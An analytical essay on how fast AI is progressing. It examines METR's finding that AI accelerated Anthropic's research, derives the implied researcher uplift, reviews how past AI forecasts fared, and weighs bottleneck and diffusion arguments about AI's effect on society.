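The result depends a good deal on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and no other change of pace. That reading is hard to defend once the unreleased models are included, because their scores kept rising quickly after the jump. There may have been both a jump and faster growth afterwards. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate matched the points quite well.

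METR is confident faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%". If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, it multiplies the pace of progress by about 1.7. The share is a subjective guess, and Anthropic's researchers disagree about it. One told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. AI was not yet making very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though staff described "signs of life".

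*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum thread begun in 2024, offers a rival explanation, which is that Anthropic may simply have adopted OpenAI's training method on a large scale a year later. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Nobody credited AI coders with that change, because they were not yet good enough. The growth of Anthropic's scores also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. This explanation fits the all-developer figure of 1.4 and METR's own view of late 2025. It does not explain why METR, having seen more evidence, now thinks AI is the main cause. Test scores in 2027 should help to decide between the two explanations, since a new training method would give faster but steady growth, while a strong feedback loop would speed growth up further.

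Outsiders cannot check METR's reasons, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the material could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to verify. METR disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic during the period and declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

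Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, note that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had a reason to make its progress look fast. However, its earlier public statement understated the speed-up. In August it said AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

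A factor of two matters because it is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company reaches it when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold, though it agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk.

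### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Doubling the pace of progress requires far more than doubling researchers' output. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) infers the uplift implied by METR's estimate. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

The derivation assumes that AI causes the whole doubling and that training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so algorithmic progress must supply all of the extra growth in effective compute. If algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold and training compute fivefold in a normal year, algorithms account for about 53% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. To double the total, their contribution must rise to 153% of a normal year's growth, which requires algorithmic progress to be 2.9 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

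Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally and that each can partly make up for a lack of the other:

algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment computation)

If computing power for experiments follows its previous trend, making algorithms improve 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour (the square of the speed-up).

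Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, growth in staff and computing power was enough to offset the rising difficulty. Difficulty now rises faster, but Anthropic cannot hire much faster than before, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to hold progress at twice the old rate. Cotra estimates that the necessary uplift after several months would be about 10, but stresses that it could be substantially higher or lower.

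With the kind of uplift Redwood Research described, it would be as if every researcher had ten days for each calendar day. This would help much more than having ten times as many staff, because large teams lose time to coordination and duplicated work.

The result depends most on the assumption that labour and experiments have equal weight. For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, labour must rise about sixfold if its weight is 0.5, fourfold if it is 0.7, and 21-fold if it is 0.3. The starting figure matters nearly as much. If Anthropic's progress has sped up by a factor of 1.4, as in METR's estimate with all developers, and algorithms supply half of normal growth, then algorithms need to improve only 1.8 times as fast. That takes about 3.2 times as much labour, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

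Cotra notes that the tenfold figure is close to the estimate from Anthropic's staff. In October they reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. The agreement is encouraging but weak, because the staff's figure comes from informal polls in which they voted with emoji on the company's chat system. METR called that figure very loose evidence.

Even if the staff are right, their answers do not show the loop becoming stronger. Reported uplift tripled between the spring survey and October. At the rate of 29 points a year that dprkay reads from METR's graph, Anthropic's index would have risen by about 14 points in those six months. Uplift would then have grown by 8% per point, slightly less than the 9% for the earlier period. The comparison is rough, since the polls asked different questions and Anthropic's index may not have the same scale as Epoch's.

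### The forecasts that followed

Cotra called the assessment the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, and thought a naive extrapolation from it pointed to superintelligence within a year. The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts five days after METR published it. Lifland and colleagues started from the 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI and noted that it had come five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

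All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They supported the new dates with several simple extrapolations and a version of their full model.

| Method | What it assumes | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's judgement about experiments keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
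| Labour uplift | The uplift that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do keeps rising as it has | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per index point | Each point on the capabilities index adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Better software alone can sustain the acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
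| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulations that match METR's estimate count | February 2027 |

The extrapolations of research taste, labour uplift and automation levels leave out any further acceleration from AI, so the dates they give could be too late. The uplift method may instead give too early a date, because staff may exaggerate the uplift. The filtered model gives a date later than February if its simulations must also match a smaller, 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026.

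Six methods point to much the same period, but nearly all of them rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The filtered model has a further weakness. It keeps only the few simulations that match a surprising observation, but these share the structure of a model that had made the observation very unlikely, and that structure may be wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

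How surprising the assessment was depends on which of METR's figures one accepts. If the acceleration is 1.4-fold and AI causes 80% of it, AI multiplies the pace of progress by about 1.3. Mowshowitz says this is the top of the range that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected for the year. The evidence would then support a much smaller revision.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) strongly revised his view towards AI automating AI research sooner, because AI is better at the work than he had realised and is improving faster. He revised his view only moderately towards progress then continuing to accelerate until it produces superintelligence. Anthropic's observations so far come from a period when its computing power was growing quickly, whereas a self-sustaining loop must work with computing power held fixed.

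### Limits on experiments

Extra labour helps less when experiments have to wait for chips, and experiments already take up most of the computing power that companies devote to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing power for the final training of products, and the rest for experiments and other trial runs.

Whether this shortage would stop the loop depends on how well researchers can make do with fewer or smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from how the mix of staff and computing at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed with relative prices between 2014 and 2024. In the basic version of their model, labour and computing power are substitutes, so more labour can make up for a fixed supply of chips. The second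 version assumes that useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. Labour and computing power are then complements, so extra labour soon stops helping. Data from four companies are not enough to tell which version is right.

Davidson thinks the Anthropic evidence rules out the strongest form of the objection. If a lack of computing power made extra labour nearly useless, AI could not have doubled the pace of progress by adding labour. But computing power could still limit progress later, as labour grows from ten times its old level to a hundred. Some algorithms also show their value only in larger training runs, so progress could slow if those runs stopped growing. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding directly addresses Davidson's doubt,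 but Anthropic redacted the analysis supporting it.

Every AI coder that a company runs uses computing power that could otherwise go to experiments, training or paying customers. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of its computing power that it gives to AI coders shows that it finds them valuable, but that share cannot exceed 100%, so it cannot keep growing this fast for long.

### Google DeepMind and the wider range of opinion

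Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). The company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company put down to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

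At the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains, in an interview covered by The News International in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may be compatible, because when ideas are getting harder to find, AI can contribute a great deal while only keeping progress steady. An executive's remark in an interview is also weaker evidence than a measured trend, and this one may refer to newer models than the October study covered.

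The difference between the companies still matters for forecasts. Anthropic may use AI more effectively in research, or its scores may be rising faster for the reason nostalgebraist gives. If Anthropic is unusual, a forecast based on it can still be right about when the first company reaches a milestone, but it will be too early for the whole industry.

Forecasters without a stake in any one company expected much less. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel about AI's effect on AI research, and published the results in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The median expert predicted that the best score on a set of very hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. That was five of the 15 problems, and earlier models had together already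 solved three, so the improvement was smaller than it looks from the percentages. Still, the panel expected that score five years too late, so it probably also underestimated how soon AI would be useful in research.

In August 2025, experts and superforecasters answered a question that bears more directly on the feedback loop. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. A year later, METR's central estimate for Anthropic was already a doubling, though it used a different measure and covered only one company.

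Researchers inside the AI companies expect more acceleration. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. Field and colleagues interviewed the more sceptical academics in 2025, before the period in which METR found the acceleration.

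## How earlier forecasts have turned out

Todd compared several groups' forecasts with events over the 18 months to October 2026 and found that nearly everyone had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to overestimate it, usually by a little. Anyone who assumed that what these leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done quite well.

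Todd argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so he has a reason to favour this result. But he says his own forecasts were also too slow, and most of the outcomes are published numbers that readers can check.

### Test scores, time horizons and revenue

FrontierMath contains hundreds of original problems that usually take expert mathematicians hours or days to solve. In August 2025, Todd forecast that the best AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, higher than most of the LEAP panel expected. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, more than three years ahead of his forecast. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of hard programming problems, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but AI reached 53% a year earlier.

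Todd blames two mistakes. In 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, and the same step from 10% takes it to 20%, not 12%.

The LEAP panel seems to have made the first mistake as late as spring 2026. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about METR's 80% time horizon, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in eight months means doubling about every seven months. That matches METR's original estimate but is much slower than its figures for recent models. In May, METR published a horizon for Claude Mythos Preview that was already 3.1 hours. Todd had forecast six hours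 by the end of the year and considers that on track.

Revenue also beat most forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies reached $100 billion by July. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may have been too high.

### Mathematics

The largest error was in AI Impacts' survey of December 2024. Its median forecast was that AI would solve a major open mathematical problem in about 2054, some 29 years later, but AI solved one within 21 months. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes how OpenAI's mathematicians directed 10,000 AI agents at the Navier–Stokes equations, which govern the flow of fluids. The agents proved that the equations can "blow up", and the proof-checking language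 Lean confirmed the result. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds more open problems by October.

Forecasters who answered later were only slightly closer. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025, a year before the result. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. This is equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few to predict such a result, in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

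The wording of the question matters here too. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035, but the question required the AI to work independently and the solution to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. Those conditions could add years to the date.

Events given a 7% chance should happen about one time in 14, so a single surprise does not prove that such a forecast was wrong. But forecasters had already underestimated AI in mathematics. In 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so.

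In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical academics would have said the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium problem. He objects to people who respond to each such event by choosing a harder test. His objection is fair against anyone who named this test in advance. It is weaker against a forecaster who expected AI to produce proofs early, because software can check them, and who predicts a late date for transformative AI because it requires work that is harder to check.

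### The 2022 tournament

The Olympiad forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 169 participants. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with AI results on the Olympiad and three tests of language models. On average, superforecasters had given these four results a 9.7% chance, and experts had given them 24.6%.

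The participants were too optimistic about some technologies other than AI. Superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of green hydrogen in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, by a factor of at least 30. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, so the experts' advantage was confined to AI, and it rests on only four results.

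Individual forecasters in both groups were less accurate than a simple rule that assumed the current trend would continue. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the rule either. The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that many of the questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which favours such rules.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

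People who follow AI closely did much better over a single year. AI Digest surveyed 421 people from November 2024 to January 2025, and Epoch AI published the results.

| Measure | Level given in the survey | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; an engineer's reference solution scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
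| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast owes a good deal to luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a score of 24%, while the survey was open. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the median respondent before the announcement had expected a score below that at the end of 2025. The forecast would have looked much worse if the survey had closed a month earlier.

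Two of the largest errors were partly due to outdated starting figures. The organisers gave 35% as the best score on Cybench, unaware that an American government institute had already measured 45%. Their revenue figure was also months old, and the true level at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have given at most $19.2 billion from the correct base. But revenue grew 4.8-fold, so better data would have removed only a small part of the error.

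Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its models' rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high. Epoch AI counts this as having happened. Binksmith and colleagues had thought the question impossible to settle because OpenAI had changed its rating system, so whether the forecast counts as a miss is a matter of judgement.

### The AI 2027 scenario

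*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes, with dates, how AI might progress until it far exceeds human ability. In its scenario, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at programming to speed up AI research, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. China steals the leading American model, and the two countries race each other at the expense of safety. The scenario has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which developers slow down.

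AI 2027 co-author Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, with roughly a one in five chance that events would move at least that quickly. Progress could therefore be much slower than in the scenario and still be faster than most of its co-authors had expected.

The group has graded its own work by estimating how fast each quantity moved compared with the scenario. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In the scenario, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence fills 2027, or months 21 to 33 after publication. The group calculated that at 65% of the pace it would fill months 32 to 51, from about the end of 2027 to the middle of 2029. The group raised its estimate of the pace to 75% in July,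 and in August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70–90%, depending on the measures included and the averaging method.

The overall grade combines forecasts that differed widely in accuracy. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than forecast. Its revenue was slightly higher than forecast, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. According to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year by September 2026, while the scenario had the largest company earning $38 billion. The grade for the 80% time horizon is either 104% or 66%, because the curve the group originally published contained an error and did not match its model.

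The political predictions have done less well. By August 2026, the group saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects into a national effort, which happens by the middle of that year in the scenario. The group also thought that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had the protection against criminals and disloyal staff that the leading company has in the scenario.

A critic at Second Thoughts argued that the 65% grade came mainly from test scores and data-centre construction, which are poor evidence of what AI can do in practice. AI's contribution to research, which matters most to the scenario, was only 17% of the predicted level. One of the graders replied that revenue, a better sign of practical use, had since overtaken the forecast. Then in November, METR's study of Anthropic led Lifland and colleagues to estimate that AI's effect on research was ahead of the scenario. A measure that moves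 from far behind to ahead within a year is too uncertain to support a precise grade, especially when forecasters choose the measures used to grade their own scenario.

Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), is a stronger point in his favour, because he wrote it before ChatGPT existed. Alexander judged it mostly right up to April 2025. Two of the errors Alexander lists were events that happened sooner than predicted. Kokotajlo expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI's first victory over people at the game Diplomacy in 2025, but both came in late 2022. He also expected a wave of AI propaganda that did not come.

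### Predictions that came too early

Some well-known predictions failed in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website's record of prominent claims, lists four misses and one success among those it had settled by September 2026. The success was a gold medal at the 2025 Olympiad. The misses were:

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025;
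- Sam Altman of OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025;
- Elon Musk, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025;
- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

This looks much worse than Todd's verdict on company leaders, partly because the website counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a complete failure. By October 2026 AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code, so Amodei may just have been early. Hinton's prediction is about five years overdue, which is too long to be explained by slight overoptimism. The website also picks the most prominent claims, which are likely to be the most extreme.

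*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* reviews eight of the essay's main predictions as of mid-2026. It rates three as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one as clearly wrong because open-source models did not fade as the essay expected.

Most forecasters were right that AI would have had no large effect on employment or national output by now. Todd, for example, wrote that most of the economy would probably continue much as normal for a while. The AI Digest results show that people who expected public alarm were too early. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found a similar pattern in an older forecasting tournament with cash prizes, where forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and, to a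 lesser extent, economic indicators.

Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's view that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but become useful at the slower pace predicted by people with long timelines. The small effects on jobs and output fit this view well, but revenue does not, since even the AI Digest respondents underestimated it by nearly half.

### What the scores can show

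Test scores make good forecasting questions because the answers are known within a year or two. No forecast of transformative AI has been checked in this way, and people who predict test scores well may not predict transformative AI well. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that AI Digest respondents, as a group, were about right on benchmarks and expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 scored just as well, so the group's accuracy on benchmarks does little to support the earlier date.

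People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize. Erdil's timelines are decades long, and a crucial difference between the two is how far they take benchmark progress as evidence of progress towards HLMI, so accurate benchmark forecasts cannot settle their dispute. Similarly, participants' accuracy on short-term questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with their views on the risks of this century. A more relevant test will come in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists.

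There are also fewer independent results than questions. Epoch AI finds that scores on different benchmarks rise together, perhaps because they reflect one underlying ability. A forecaster who made the single mistake of not expecting the faster trend after 2024 to last would have guessed too low on FrontierMath, programming tests and time horizons. If progress had returned to its older pace, many of the forecasters who now look too cautious would have been more accurate than the others.

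Extending the recent trend has the best record for forecasting measured abilities one or two years ahead. It did better than individual judgement in 2022, and Todd's errors came largely from departing from it. The SWE-bench and revenue forecasts show that it can still be wrong. Broad surveys of AI researchers have done worst on mathematics, the one major milestone that has arrived. It is too early to credit the AI Futures Model for its dates, and it did not predict the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic.

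This record is a good reason to distrust forecasts that assume AI abilities will soon go back to improving at their pre-2024 pace. It is much weaker evidence for any particular date for transformative AI, and it does not support people who expected large economic effects by now.

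## The gap between AI capability and society's adjustment

AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected, but so far it has changed the wider economy very little. People who expect a destabilising transition think AI will start to change society faster than institutions can adjust.

Suppose AI makes possible 200 new kinds of product that need their own rules, such as drugs, drones and financial instruments, and a country's regulators can write rules for ten a year. The regulators keep up if the products arrive over 20 years. But if they arrive over five years, 150 are on sale without rules by the end of that time, and the regulators need another 15 years to catch up.

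Regulators might learn to work faster, perhaps with AI's help. The dispute is therefore about how quickly AI will change life outside the laboratory and how quickly institutions can respond.

### From invention to everyday use

The best-known case for slow effects is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because every advance has to pass through three stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. Diffusion spreads the products into everyday use, which includes reorganising work around them. Narayanan uses programming as an example in slides of the same title. The language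 model is the invention and an AI code editor is the product. Individuals then start to make simple apps with it, and much later people may adapt fully and have software made to suit each of them.

Invention needs chips and new ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that AI researchers crowd around popular ideas, and note that one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of the past decade. This worry is the weakest part of their case, because METR found Anthropic's models improving much faster in 2026. But they do not rely on it, and say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast.

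Innovation is slow where mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only a few hours of games against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but developing them has taken more than two decades because each round of road tests had to be safe before developers could attempt a larger one. Much of what an organisation knows is unwritten, so developers may have to repeat this slow process in each industry, and sometimes in each firm.

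Diffusion depends on people changing how they work. Electricity made factories more productive only after a long delay, once owners had rebuilt them around production lines, given workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained them. Safety concerns slow diffusion further. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether an offender will commit another crime, and found that most still used decades-old statistical methods. Hospitals also have reason to be careful. One tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real use.

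They also argue that automation changes which work is valuable. Once a machine can do a task cheaply, the price of that task falls and people move to work machines cannot yet do. There would then be no single date when most of the economy became automated, even if machines eventually did everything people do today.

The two have since moved closer to those who expect rapid progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects. They criticise both people who assume that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and people who treat present institutions as fixed. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years.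 Kapoor and colleagues would treat that delay as a problem to solve, perhaps by testing more drugs in computer simulations. Such reforms would bring the benefits sooner but also remove some of the delays that the argument for gradual change depends on.

### How much a bottleneck matters

A short formula gives the effect of a bottleneck. If AI makes a share s of a job k times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

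1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

The part of a job that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can get, a principle computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. If AI speeds up eight hours of a ten-hour job tenfold, those eight hours shrink to 48 minutes and the other two hours stay the same. The job then takes 2.8 hours, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the job would still take two hours, so no improvement in AI at those tasks could make it more than five times as fast.

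| Share of the job that AI speeds up | AI ten times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | None |

Both sides can find support in these numbers. With 80% of the work automated, making AI another ten times faster adds little. That fits the past few years, when AI improved enormously at some tasks but total output hardly changed. But with AI at 100 times human speed, raising the automated share from 80% to 95% more than triples the gain, and automating the last 5% multiplies it by six again. Bottlenecks therefore limit the gain for a long time, and most of it comes when the last steps are automated. The overall change could still be gradual if different jobs reach that point decades apart, but it would be sudden if one general system replaced the last human steps in many jobs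 within a few years.

The formula assumes that the slow part of a job stays the same, but it may shrink or grow. A firm that finds human review too slow may review less. AI may also add to the slow part, since a programmer who produces three times as much code gives colleagues three times as much to check.

### What people have gained from AI so far

Programmers have adopted AI earlier and more thoroughly than most workers, and software is produced in stages that researchers can measure. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, between 2022 and 2026. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The study covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer,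 and agents that work alone. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Stage of production | Output after adopting AI, as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every stage, from 17-fold for lines of code to 30% for finished software. Amdahl's law gives the same 30% if writing code is about a quarter of the work behind a release and AI does it 17 times as fast. In Demirer and colleagues' model, the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that each unit of code needs a fixed amount of human work, while above 1 code could largely replace that work. At 0.25, even unlimited AI code would bring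 only a limited gain in releases.

More new apps appeared in three of the four app marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

The study was not randomised, so developers may have adopted a tool just when they had a lot to do. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by matching people on their previous 12 weeks of activity and by running the same test on coding tools without AI. They could not see most companies' internal software or measure quality directly. The bottleneck seems to be easing a little, since autocomplete alone raised releases by 10% and later tools brought the total increase to 30%.

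In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech and found a similar pattern. Nearly half the scientists used AI every day. On average, they said it saved them almost seven hours a week, enough for about a fifth more work in a 40-hour week, and they spent most of that time on more research. But about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with 25% who said it had shrunk. AI helps them think of ideas and analyse data, but they still have to run the experiments and check what AI produces. They also reported a drift towards safer questions. The estimate of time saved may be too high, because the scientists reported it themselves and two of the three organisations behind the study sell AI. The backlog finding is more believable, because neither company gains from reporting it.

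Figures for adoption vary with what researchers count. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as evidence that diffusion is slow. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to their essay, puts more weight on how fast use is growing, and cites a study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. A lawyer who asks a chatbot one question a month would count towards the 79% but add very little to the share of working hours.

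Neither measure shows up clearly in national statistics. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows 12 indicators that should move if AI is causing explosive growth. In July 2026, the lab saw no decisive evidence of such growth.

### A century of progress in a decade

The case for sudden effects starts from how much research AI could do. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while AI's grows about 25-fold. This is because running a model of a given ability becomes ten times as efficient each year and the supply of chips to run it grows 2.5-fold. AI's growth hardly affects total research effort while AI contributes little, but once AI does as much research as people do, the total grows at close to AI's pace.

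MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of technological progress into ten years would take a 600-fold rise in research effort, or nearly a doubling each year, after allowing for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find. They round this up to 1,000 and multiply by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which brings the required rise to 10,000-fold. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches that of human researchers, or about ten million-fold in a decade. That is a thousand times the required rise, and they conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

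The conclusion depends on the tenfold allowance for experiments, which is an assumption. By Amdahl's law, progress cannot become ten times as fast unless AI speeds up at least 90% of the work, even with an unlimited number of AI researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could put millions of years' worth of thought into choosing the best experiments, replace some with simulations and eventually run others with robots. They also point out that only the average across all fields matters, so rapid progress in mathematics and computer science could make up for a standstill in medicine. This last reply supports their estimate of total progress better than their conclusion about society, because a century of progress in mathematics would disrupt governments less than a century of progress in weapons.

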